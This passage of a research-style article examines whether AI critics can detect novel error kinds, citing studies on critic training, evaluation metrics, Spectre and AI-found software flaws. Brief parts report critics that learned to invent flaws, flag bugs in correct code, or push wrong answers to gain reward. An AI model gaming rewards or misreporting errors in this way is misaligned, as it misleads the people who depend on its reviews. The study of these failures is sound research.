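# Can a model's critiques find errors of a kind absent from its training data?

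## What a critique is and how a model learns to give one

A critique is a statement that a piece of work contains an error, with an explanation of where the error is and why it is an error. People write critiques of code, proofs, manuscripts and medical notes. Language models now write them too, often about the output of other models, and a model in this role is called a critic. The critic compares the work with a standard, which is whatever the work must satisfy to be correct, such as a specification, a rule of inference, a fact or a stated aim. Errors that violate a standard in the same way are of the same kind. Examples of kinds are reading one element past the end of a list in a program and assuming the conclusion in a proof.

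Any critic's training data contains some kinds of error and lacks others. The question is whether the critic can find errors of the missing kinds, or only new examples of the kinds in its training data.

The answer matters because people rely on AI review most where they cannot check the work themselves. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI review sponsored the survey, and 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. But reviewers are under pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the size of the changes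 engineers submit at the company roughly doubled in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Dependence on AI review may go further in mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, set out to train a proof checker that needs no reference solution, since an open problem has none.

Compilers, test suites and static analysers (programs that scan code for known patterns of fault) already catch many familiar errors without a language model. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* that static analysers work from predefined rules, which limits their ability to detect new types of flaw. So the errors left for the critic will tend to include those nobody wrote a rule for, and a reader who cannot follow the work will not catch them either.

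### Four ways to make a critic

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text and code, and each prediction leads to small changes in its parameters, the numbers inside it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Ordinary web text includes bug reports, referee reports and forum corrections, so a model has usually been trained on many critiques before anyone tries to train it specifically to give them.

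The simplest method is to prompt a model to look for errors in a piece of work, without changing its parameters. This can outperform specialized tools. Li and colleagues gave this kind of prompt to two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and tested them on 265 known vulnerabilities. Of the 110 in C and C++, Codex found 66 and Claude Code found 65. Two tools that other researchers had built to find vulnerabilities, also using language models, found a total of two. A prompted model relies on what it learned about errors in earlier training, and outsiders rarely know what that training contained.

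Fine-tuning on written critiques gives the model direct examples, each pairing a flawed piece of work with a good critique of it. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to that critique. *Retrieval is Not Enough* (2025) gives the objective for a critic of question-answering systems: minimise the sum, over all examples, of −log p(critique | question, documents, faulty answer, desired answer). The critiques are expensive because they come from people or from a stronger model. The objective also favours text that looks like the reference critique, and a model can get good at producing such text without getting much better at checking. In *RefCritic* (2025), Tang, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 critiques of mathematical solutions. This raised the accuracy of its verdicts on solutions to AIME 2025, a hard competition, from 51.8% to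 80.6%. Yet when the model that had written the solutions revised them using these critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

Planting errors is one way around the shortage of examples. A person, a program or a model inserts an error into correct work, so the developer knows exactly where it is. Natural errors, made in the ordinary course of work, come without that label. OpenAI trained its 2024 code critic, CriticGPT, partly on planted errors. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fully automates the process, starting from 974 short programming problems with reference solutions. A program changes each solution in one place, by swapping a comparison or arithmetic operator, shifting an index by one, or dropping a condition, and keeps the result only if it fails a test that the original passes. This produces 7,358 bugs. The model then earns a reward for producing a counterexample, an input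 for which the altered program and the original give different outputs. Half the programs in this stage are correct, and the model earns nothing for offering a counterexample to one of those.

The list of edits in such a scheme is also a list of kinds of error. An experimenter can leave one out of training and test for it later, but the critic practises only on errors that somebody thought to plant. Having a model plant the errors widens the range but doesn't quite remove the limit. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), one model plants bugs and another learns to repair them. The planter is rewarded for bugs that the repairer fixes some of the time, and penalised equally for bugs that the repairer always fixes and bugs that it never fixes. This rule makes sense as teaching, but it also steers practice away from bugs that the repairer cannot yet fix at all.

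Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the critic without an example critique to imitate. The critic writes many critiques, a scoring rule rates each one, and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely. The rule can reward a correct verdict, a useful correction, or both, and this choice matters a good deal.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, used two small models: an actor that answers a mathematical question, and a critic whose comments the actor uses to revise its answer. When they rewarded the critic only for the outcome of the revision, it either encouraged the actor to keep wrong answers or led it to change right ones, depending on the exact reward formula. They then trained the critic in two stages. The first gives a reward of 1 if the critic's verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second rewards correct revisions, keeps a smaller reward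 for correct verdicts, and penalises drift away from the first-stage critic. On the MATH benchmark, with a 7-billion-parameter model, verdict accuracy reached 85.2%, against 67.6% for fine-tuning alone, and the actor's accuracy after revision reached 58.4%, against 45.7% with no critic.

RefCritic combines the same two signals in its reward, R_j + λR_r. R_j is 1 when the critic's verdict is correct, R_r is the share of revised answers that are correct, and λ sets the balance between them. R_r counts only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong solution. With this training, accuracy after revision rose to 21.2% from 15.0%, where it had stalled.

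Rewarding only results can also teach a model to report errors that don't exist. *PreciseCoder* (2026) found that when models were rewarded only for passing tests in debugging, they learned to edit more and to report bugs in correct code.

Critique-RL and RefCritic both report gains on "out-of-distribution" tests, but these gains don't show that a critic can find new kinds of error. For Critique-RL, Xi and colleagues trained on three sets of mathematical problems and tested on two others, SVAMP (simple word problems) and TheoremQA (questions that call for a theorem). With the larger critic, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP and from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA. For RefCritic, Tang and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on programming and graduate-level science; the better of their two base models rose from 51.0% to 54.1% on the programming set. The problems were new in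 both cases, and in RefCritic the subjects were too, but the same kinds of error, such as a misread condition or a forgotten case, occur in arithmetic exercises, theorem questions and computer programs. Neither team sorted the errors by kind or kept any kind out of training, so familiar kinds could account for the whole gain. The same limitation applies to *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a newer study that tests its critics on unseen tasks and with unseen base models.

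In practice, developers mix these methods. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trains a critic to look for misquoted table entries, first by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's output and then by RL on verified labels. The data also included four types of planted error.

### Flagging, locating, explaining, correcting

A full critique flags the work as faulty, locates the fault, explains why it is one, and often proposes a correction. Some scoring schemes treat these as ordered steps, each depending on the one before. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether recommendation systems notice faulty requests, gives up to two points for naming the cause of the problem, but none if the model failed to detect a problem.

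Models do not always progress in that order. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) gave 15 openly available models pairs of clinical notes that differed in a single sentence, which contained a medical error in one of the notes. The models saw each note separately. Random guessing gets both notes in a pair right 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that. Many flagged both notes as wrong. Yet on the main English test set, the evidence those models cited included the erroneous sentence in about 70% of the failed pairs. The models often located the error but could not tell the wrong sentence from the correct one. These models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The one commercial model in the study, GPT-5 mini, got 42.3% of pairs right on the same test set, so stronger critics may well do better.

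A correct flag can also come with a bad explanation. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their proof checker for matching human experts' scores, and noticed that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while inventing the flaws. They then trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. After they added its ratings to the reward, the average quality of the critiques, as rated by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

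Correcting errors is also a separate skill from flagging them. The fine-tuned critic in RefCritic flagged errors well, but its critiques hardly helped to correct them. Conversely, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recover from mistakes inserted into their reasoning without flagging or explaining them. Skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at finding someone else's errors either. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) concludes that a model's ability to solve problems has little bearing on its ability to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution.

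These distinctions matter for unfamiliar errors. A flag without an explanation may be a lucky guess or reflect a general suspicion of odd-looking work. A correct explanation is much better evidence that the critic has found the error.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Recall is the share of real errors that the critic finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. A false alarm is a flag on correct work, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the critic flags. Recall depends only on how the critic handles flawed work, and the false-alarm rate only on how it handles correct work. Precision also depends on how common errors are, an effect people tend to misjudge.

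Take 1,000 functions of which 10 contain a flaw, and a critic with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 7 of the 10 flawed functions. It also flags 10% of the 990 sound ones, which makes 99. Of its 106 flags, 7 are right, a precision of 6.6%. The same critic looks excellent on a test set in which half the functions are flawed:

| | 10 flawed in 1,000 | 500 flawed in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
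| True flags | 7 | 350 |
| False alarms | 99 | 50 |
| Precision | 6.6% | 87.5% |
| F1 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

F1, in the last row, is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). It is high only when both are high. But on balanced data, a critic can get an F1 of two thirds just by flagging everything, since its recall is then 1 and its precision is one half. Zhang and Beheshti saw this problem in practice. On their main English set, the three models with the highest F1 were the three worst at telling the paired notes apart. Some benchmarks also define F1 differently. On ProcessBench, where the critic must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, F1 is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and on sound solutions.

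Many critics give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. AUC summarizes a critic's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUC does not vary with how common errors are, it is good for comparing critics but poor for predicting how many false alarms a user will face.

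How precise a critic needs to be depends on the benefits and harms of its flags. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an account of OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) value a flag at P(correct) × the loss prevented, minus the effort of checking it, minus P(incorrect) × the damage of a false alarm. Suppose checking a flag uses 1 unit, a false alarm does 1 further unit of damage, and a caught bug saves 20. The flag is then worth raising if its chance of being right exceeds 2/21, or about 9.5%, so the critic with 6.6% precision falls short. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool. That is sensible, but it may make the critic miss more unfamiliar errors in particular, if its confidence is lowest on those.

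The trade-off shows up between products. On current open-source projects, Li and colleagues judged 2 of Codex's 22 warnings in C and C++ to be false, and 7 of its 22 in Java. For Claude Code the false share was 74% and 82%. Yet on the known Java vulnerabilities Claude Code had found 127 of 155 to Codex's 99. (Codex itself did the judging of the warnings; a manual check of 621 of them agreed with it 94% of the time.)

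All these measures need someone to list the real errors. Trębacz and colleagues measured their reviewer's recall on issues that people had already confirmed, and acknowledge that the test does not show whether its other findings are correct. On their benchmark of known vulnerabilities, Li and colleagues counted a warning in an affected file as false if it did not match the known flaw, though they grant that some of these warnings might be genuine. If a critic had found a real error of a new kind in such a file, its measured precision would have fallen.

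## What makes a kind of error new, and how to show it was absent from training

Whether an error counts as new depends on how specifically we describe it. Every bug is new if the description includes its exact location in a particular program, but none is if the description is as broad as "the program does something its author did not intend". The claim that a critic found a new kind of error therefore means little until someone specifies how detailed the descriptions should be.

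### One flaw at three grains

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software, nearly all of them without human steering. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let a remote attacker crash the machine, and OpenBSD has since patched it.

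In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine and, in effect, asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy screened the reports. Searching OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

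The flaw is in code that tracks which data the other machine has received. Described most specifically, the flaw is that one place in this code checks the end of a range but not the start. As far as anyone knows, nobody had reported this before, so the flaw is new when described this specifically.

At a middle level of detail, the flaw is an interaction of conditions. The missing check is normally harmless, and a later step can normally rely on two conditions never being true together. But without the check, the system accepts values so extreme that a comparison between numbers goes wrong. Both conditions then come out true and the system crashes. Programmers have often seen individually harmless faults combine to cause a failure, but perhaps never these particular faults.

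Described most broadly, the error is an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space allotted to it and the result wraps round to a wrong value. Warnings about this have appeared in textbooks for decades, and it has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue that sorts software flaws into numbered types.

We can choose between these descriptions by asking how much each would have helped a person looking for the flaw. Someone told to look for integer overflows would have examined the comparison and found that it works for every value that normal network traffic produces. They would still have had to notice that abnormal values could get in and that the later step could not handle them. So "integer overflow" leaves out most of what they had to work out. The most detailed description is too narrow, because it would make every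 discovery count as new.

Carlini and colleagues lean towards the coarse description. They write that there are "only so many classes of vulnerabilities", and credit the model's success partly to an encyclopedic knowledge of earlier bugs. They add that most people who find flaws also reuse known classes.

A flaw can be old and very hard to find without being new in kind. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. People had tested FFmpeg for years with fuzzers, programs that feed in millions of random files and watch for crashes, without finding it. The code reserves one number to mean "nothing here", but an extreme video file can make an ordinary counter reach the same number. FFmpeg then writes outside the proper area of memory, which is one of the most familiar kinds of software error.

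An experimenter can at least decide how finely to divide errors into kinds before seeing the results. An existing catalogue such as the CWE, which later experiments use to decide what to leave out of training, helps with this. The catalogue has broad types with narrower ones beneath them, so it doesn't settle which level is right, but it stops anyone from choosing the description that makes the critic look best.

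### Five levels of novelty

Whether a kind of error is new also depends on what the critic was trained on. A useful scale of novelty has five levels, each further from the training data than the last.

1. A new instance of a familiar kind. A critic that trained on off-by-one errors finds another in a program it has never seen.
2. A familiar kind from a new source or subject. The critic trained on errors that a program planted and now reads errors that people made, or it trained on mathematics and now reads code, like RefCritic in the previous section.
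3. A kind left out of the critic's own training but described in pretraining text. Nobody fine-tuned the critic on integer overflows, but the textbooks in its pretraining data explain them.
4. A kind described nowhere that breaks a rule the critic knows or is given. A team devises a notation this week, and the critic, with the definition in front of it, finds a formula that violates it in a way nobody has written about.
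5. A fault that breaks no stated rule. People must extend the standard before they can say what the error violates.

The same error can be at different levels for different critics, and an error nobody has found before can still be at level 1. If "integer overflow" is the right description of the OpenBSD flaw, the flaw was at level 1 or level 3 for Mythos Preview, depending on whether the model's later training included practice on overflows. Carlini and colleagues say only that they did not explicitly train the model for its security abilities, which grew out of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If the flaw is instead described by the conditions that interact to cause it, it is arguably at level 4, because this way of breaking a rule that any programmer knows may never have been described.

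Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether any document in the training data describes the kind of error. The difference between levels 4 and 5 concerns the standard and is easier to see in hardware.

### Spectre and the limits of a written standard

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a toy processor that always divides correctly. A division takes 32 clock cycles, except when the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one cycle. If the divisor is secret, anyone who can time the division learns something about it. The processor still meets its written standard, the instruction set architecture (ISA), which specifies what each instruction does to memory and registers.

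Reineke states that standard formally. Let σ be the complete state of the chip and σ_arch the part the ISA describes. Starting from any σ, we record σ_arch each time the chip completes an instruction. The chip is correct if this record equals the sequence the ISA prescribes from the same initial σ_arch, and σ_arch never changes between completions. The definition covers neither timing nor the contents of the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data.

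Real chips had a much worse leak of this type. In January 2018, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues described a family of attacks on processors from Intel, AMD and others in *Spectre Attacks*. When a program reaches a decision that depends on a value still on its way from memory, which can take hundreds of cycles to arrive, the processor saves its state, guesses the outcome and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards the work and restores the saved state, but not the cache. An attacker can induce a wrong guess that makes the processor read a secret the program's own safety check would have protected. The discarded work leaves a trace in the cache, and the attacker recovers the secret by timing later reads.

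All this is compatible with the ISA, because the registers and memory end up as they should. Kocher and colleagues report that people had assumed the discarded work did not affect security. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) argues that such vulnerabilities are design flaws and not processor bugs, because they do not arise from errata, the listed ways a chip departs from its specification. Kocher and colleagues concluded that ISAs would have to change so that hardware and software developers could agree on what a chip is allowed to reveal.

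Researchers have since written standards of that sort, called leakage contracts. In Reineke's plain-language example, a multiplication may reveal the second number multiplied, and a memory access may reveal which address it used. Running a program under this contract produces a list of everything the program may leak. The program is secure if the list does not depend on any secret. A chip satisfies the contract if any two runs that an attacker can tell apart also produce different lists, so the contract covers every leak. Under this contract, the toy processor is faulty because its division leaks and the contract mentions only multiplication and memory access.

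Once such a standard exists, a computer can look for violations, so a fault that was level 5 in 2018 is now a routine target. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) describes a way to check processor designs for violations before manufacture.

Automated tools still depend on someone first extending the standard they check against. *SPECTECTOR* (2018) presents a tool that checks programs for Spectre-type leaks, using a model of how the processor guesses. The tool can pass a leaking program as secure if that model omits something an attacker can observe on the real chip. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) notes that no analysis can account for future chips and calls for methods that people can easily extend each time someone discovers a new form of guessing.

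A critic trained only on text from before 2018 would have been right to say that the chips met their specification. A broader question, such as whether one program could read another's secrets, would have let it use more of what was already known. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier attacks that extracted information through caches and through the circuits that predict a program's next step. It was also public knowledge that processors guess which instructions come next and start running them early. A critic could have reasoned that work the processor later discards can access data the program should never reach, that this access leaves a trace in the cache, and that timing reveals what is in the cache.

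Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, independently reached partly overlapping results, which is some evidence that the idea was within reach. But the same body of text also contained the assumption that discarded work was harmless, and a critic relying on what experts usually wrote would have repeated it. The attack also depended on undocumented behaviour that varied between chips. Some of the tests by Kocher and colleagues worked on Intel's Skylake processors but not on its older Haswell ones. A critic with only text could have raised a well-argued suspicion, but confirming it took experiments on hardware.

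How finely a standard is described matters as much as how finely an error is described. Keeping one program's data separate from another's was a well-known aim of computer security long before 2018. Judged against that aim, Spectre broke a known rule and is at level 4. It reaches level 5 only when judged against the detailed specification, which is what a chip designer would normally check. A user who wants a critic to find such faults should therefore give it the purpose of the work as well as the specification. This will probably produce more false alarms, because a broad aim leaves more room for argument about what violates it.

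### Four ways to show that a kind was absent

The simplest test is to leave one kind of error out of the fine-tuning data and see whether the critic finds it. The experimenter chooses that data, so the test is easy to run and fairly well controlled. It can only establish level 3, though, because the underlying model's pretraining data may include text about that kind of error.

Even within the fine-tuning data, a kind of error can remain under another label. In *ToolCritic*, Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on eight types of mistake that AI assistants make when they use outside software, such as a bus-booking service. They note that the mistakes often occur together. For example, an assistant that searches for buses before the user has named a date acts too early and also supplies a wrong detail, because it has to make up the date. Their critic reports only the main mistake.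 If an experimenter removed every example labelled "wrong detail", the training data would still contain wrong details in examples labelled "too early".

Another test uses errors first reported after the training cutoff, the date of the latest text in the model's training data, so the critic cannot have read the report. But errors are often reported long after they are made, and developers sometimes publish a fix without announcing the flaw until later, so the training data may still include the error or its fix. The larger weakness is that a newly reported error can be of a familiar kind, such as the integer overflows reported every week.

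The strictest version of this test uses flaws that nobody has found yet. Carlini and colleagues turned to such flaws because Mythos Preview had come close to the top of their existing benchmarks, and because those benchmarks relied on known flaws, which made it hard to tell a new ability from a remembered solution. When they asked the model to exploit a set of known flaws in Linux, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. They argue that a flaw nobody knew of cannot have been in the training corpus, so the model's discovery of it must be genuine.

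That is right about the flaw itself, so the model could not have remembered the answer, but it could still have used everything it had read about similar flaws. The choice of targets probably favoured familiar kinds as well. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, partly because an existing tool, Address Sanitizer, can confirm them. With its help, all 112 bugs that an earlier model reported in the Firefox browser turned out to be real. But a tool can confirm an error only if somebody has already written down the rule that the error breaks, so a search built around such a tool will tend to miss level 5 errors altogether.

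Inventing a rule gives much better control. If an experimenter makes up a notation or a logical system and publishes nothing about it, no training text can describe the errors that violate it. This is the most direct way to reach level 4, and the next section describes experiments that use it. However, a new rule can still be broken in a familiar way, such as by applying it to the wrong symbol. Invented systems also tend to be small and fully specified, whereas reviewers of real code or papers often have to work out which rules apply. And once the experimenter publishes the test, later models may train on it.

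The most direct way to check whether a kind of error was absent from training is to search the training corpus for it. Usually only the developer can do this, since outsiders seldom have the data. A search for exact words will miss descriptions in other words or other languages. It will also miss unlabelled examples. Public code contains many bugs that no one has noticed, and a model may learn something from them. The searcher also has to decide how broadly to define the kind, which brings back the problem of grain. A search for the OpenBSD function would find no report of the flaw, while a search for "integer overflow" would find more than anyone could read.

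None of these tests alone proves absence, but some of their weaknesses do not overlap. Testing an invented rule on a model whose training data can be searched would come closest to demonstrating level 4.

### When a model helps to write the list of errors

All these tests rely on a list of kinds of error, and that list can omit the same kinds that the critic misses. If researchers collect errors by asking a model to find them, any kind the model misses will be left off the list, and a later test against that list will show no gap.

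*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) built its list of faults this way. Its benchmark concerns models that answer questions from supplied documents, reasoning step by step. A step is faulty if the documents do not support it. The researchers asked one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to criticise steps in its own words, without a list of categories, and it flagged more than 30,000 steps. A program grouped the descriptions by similarity into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into eight categories, such as "Contradiction" and "Reversed Reasoning".

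Faults could be lost at several points. The researchers excluded every step the model did not flag. The grouping program then required at least 50 descriptions to form a cluster and left 14% of the descriptions unassigned, and a rare kind of fault would be among those. Human annotators labelled the final test set, but they chose from the eight categories. The researchers had also picked the test material from cases where three model judges disagreed, and a fault that all three overlooked would have counted as agreement. One of those judges had also supplied the original critiques.

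Pham and colleagues tested for part of this problem by repeating the whole process with a model from another family, Gemma-4-31B, and arrived at the same eight categories. The proportions were similar for most, although "Reversed Reasoning" fell from 25.7% to 13.3% of one group of faults when they sorted the second model's critiques into the original categories. This is good evidence that the list does not merely reflect one model's vocabulary, but weaker evidence that it is complete, because two models trained on similar text may well miss the same kinds of fault.

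People also merged the clusters into the final categories both times. In the repeat, they put a cluster named "Direct Contextual Contradiction" into "Wrong Argument Reading", but one named "Contextual Contradiction" into "Contradiction". (The two clusters came from different sorts of question, each with its own four categories.) With that much freedom, they could have missed a ninth category by merging it into one of the eight.

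The list helps critics find the faults on it. When Pham and colleagues removed it from the prompt, Gemma's F1 for detecting faulty steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8, and Qwen's from 74.6 to 68.7. They did not test whether the list makes critics less likely to notice faults that are not on it.

Hamad and colleagues took the eight types of error for ToolCritic from a review of earlier research, so their list doesn't depend on one model's critiques. They had a model plant 300 examples of each type in correct dialogues and fine-tuned a smaller model on most of the resulting dialogues. They ask whether their critic generalises to new types of error, and answer that the eight types covered everything, because people who inspected 100 dialogues between users and the model Claude 3 Sonnet found no error outside the list.

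People did the inspection to test the list of error types. Nobody gave the critic an unlisted error, so the inspection doesn't show whether it would notice one. The sample was also small, even for testing the list. If 3% of dialogues contained an unlisted error, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The sample covered only one assistant and one collection of dialogues, in which the assistant uses at most one tool per turn. Hamad and colleagues say that using several tools per turn would require new error types.

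Another reason nothing fell outside the list is that its types are so broad that almost any mistake fits one of them. They include calling the wrong tool, supplying incorrect details, and giving a reply that contradicts the tool's output. The GRACE category "Groundedness Violation" is also broad, since it covers any claim that the documents do not support. A coarse list can always look complete, just as the label "integer overflow" made the OpenBSD flaw look old.

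A better way to find unlisted kinds of error is to start from a failure that is evident without a critic, such as a crash, a wrong final answer or an experiment that others cannot repeat. Investigators can trace the failure to its cause, then ask whether a critic checking for the listed categories would have found that cause.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Some striking recent discoveries cannot yet be placed on the scale. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods.

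The level depends on those methods. If a model applied a known kind of attack to a scheme nobody had tried it on, the discovery belongs at level 1 or 2, or at level 3 if that kind of attack appeared only in the model's pretraining text. An attack unlike any in print would put the discovery at level 4, because designers of cryptography publish claims about how much work an attacker would need, and the attack would disprove such a claim. Level 5 seems less likely for the same reason.

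Anthropic was much more open about an earlier set of results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. An outside commentary, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that the HAWK result is easy to verify because anyone can run the attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but experts may still have to judge whether the theorem states the right thing.

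Checks like these establish that a weakness is real. To judge how new it is, a cryptographer would have to compare the method with earlier attacks. The July description makes this comparison possible, but the December statement does not. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, and they do not say how much of the work the models did.

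## Recognising a familiar error and working out that a rule is broken

A critic can find an error by noticing that the work resembles faulty work it has seen before (recognition), or by working out what the standard requires and seeing that the work does something else (derivation). A teacher who marks 17 + 25 = 32 as wrong may have recognised the common mistake of forgetting to carry the one, or may have redone the sum, which only requires knowing how to add.

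Recognising an error and working out that a rule is broken both find familiar errors. The difference between them matters mainly for new kinds of error, because recognition relies on earlier examples and there are none.

### The two accounts

Recognition treats critique as a problem of estimation. Let x be a piece of work and f the features that the critic extracts from it, such as a division sign next to a zero. From past examples, each labelled sound or faulty, the critic estimates P(error | f), and it flags the work if the estimate exceeds some threshold. By Bayes' rule, the estimate is high when f is much more common in faulty work than in sound work. If the faulty examples belonged to n kinds, the critic's picture of faulty work is a weighted mixture:

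P(f | error) = w₁ P(f | kind 1) + … + wₙ P(f | kind n)

Here w₁ is the share of errors of kind 1, and so on. A kind that never appeared among the examples has no term in the sum. The critic may still flag an error of that kind, but only if the error happens to share features with a familiar kind.

In derivation, the critic checks the work against the standard S, which we can write as a list of conditions s₁, …, sₘ. The work is correct if it satisfies all of them, and the critic flags it on finding one that it violates. The critic needs only S and some way of working out whether the work satisfies it, so it doesn't need examples of past errors. It can also explain the flag, because it has identified which condition failed and where.

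The definition also doesn't specify how the critic became able to work out that a rule is broken. A language model may well have learned to do this from examples of other people's reasoning. A capable critic will probably both recognise familiar errors and work out new ones, as Claude Mythos Preview seems to have done when it guessed at flaws and then tested its guesses.

### Why a critic might miss every new kind

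The argument for pessimism runs as follows:

1. A critic learns to find errors from examples.
2. What it learns from examples covers only errors that resemble them.
3. Errors of a new kind resemble none of the examples.
4. So the critic will not find errors of a new kind.

A critic that only recognises familiar errors can find only errors that resemble the ones it has seen. But the examples a critic learns from can include correct work as well as errors. A child who has learned addition entirely from correct sums can reject 7 + 5 = 13 without ever having seen anyone make that mistake. Most of a language model's training data is likewise correct work, and a good deal of it states rules outright. Learning from such examples doesn't imply that the critic can find only errors that resemble the ones it has seen.

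New kinds of error also probably resemble some of the old ones. Whether they do depends on how finely we divide errors into kinds, as with the OpenBSD flaw. Some features, such as a line that contradicts an earlier one, also occur in many kinds of error. A critic that has learned to notice contradictions may therefore catch errors of a kind absent from its training data, so recognition could work for moderately novel errors.

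A critic might be able to work out that a rule is broken and still not do so. Suppose a developer rewards it for correct verdicts on familiar errors. If recognising those errors is enough to earn the reward, nothing in the training favours the harder work of reasoning from the rule. This is a good argument for pessimism, but it concerns the critic's habits rather than its abilities, and only experiments can settle it.

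### Why knowing what is right might be enough

The argument for optimism has the same shape:

1. An error is a departure from the standard.
2. The critic knows the standard.
3. Anyone who knows the standard can tell whether a piece of work departs from it.
4. So the critic can find any error, whatever its kind.

Lean, a proof checker, comes very close to meeting these conditions. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows by a fixed set of rules. Barring a bug in that core, Lean rejects every invalid step, whether the fallacy is well known or one that nobody has committed before. It does this without training on faulty proofs or any record of the mistakes mathematicians tend to make.

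Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about negative numbers but declares n to be a natural number, which in Lean means 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement "if n < 0, then n² = 7" can then be proved, because no natural number is below 0 and so no value of n can make the statement false. Lean correctly accepts the proof, since its rules cover only whether the proof establishes the statement. Similarly, the chips that were vulnerable to Spectre met their specification. Derivation can find only departures from what the standard covers, so it cannot find faults at level 5.

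The other premises are also doubtful for ordinary critics. The rules of chess are enough, in principle, to work out whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody has done it. Lean avoids this difficulty because a formal proof sets out every step. Someone reviewing a computer program, however, has to work out what it does with different inputs, and no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever divide by zero.

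Most reviewers do not receive a complete list of rules. They rely on memory for much of the standard, and what they remember may not fit the case. Even a critic given the right rules may keep applying the ones it learned earlier. Researchers can test for this by changing the rules.

### When multiplication means division

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a task they call PrEx. They gave the models a program in C*, a small language that looks like C, along with the language's grammar and rules. The model had to decide whether the program would run or halt with an error and, if it would halt, cite the number of the violated rule. An answer counted as correct only if both the verdict and the rule number were right.

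The rules came in two styles. Small-step semantics breaks execution into the smallest possible operations. For division, one rule covers nonzero divisors, another makes division by zero an error, and separate rules work out the numbers on either side of the sign. The K framework uses coarser rules and handles such intermediate steps itself. Marinov and colleagues included both styles in case models find one easier to follow.

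The researchers began with 491 valid programs. People had adapted 162 of these from coding exercises, with a median length of 19 lines. A language model had translated another 165 from solutions to competition problems, with a median of 106 lines. A fuzzer, here a tool that generates random valid programs, produced the remaining 164, with a median of 786 lines. The researchers then made five copies of each program and planted a different error in each copy: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a modulo by zero (the remainder after dividing by zero), or the use of an undeclared variable. This made 2,946 programs, one sixth of them valid.

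Each model judged these programs under three sets of rules. The first set was ordinary. In the second, pairs of familiar symbols had their meanings swapped, such as + and −, * and /, and < and >. In the third, unfamiliar symbols replaced the operators and keywords, so that ★, for example, meant addition. The researchers rewrote the programs to match each set, so a program looked different under each but always did the same thing.

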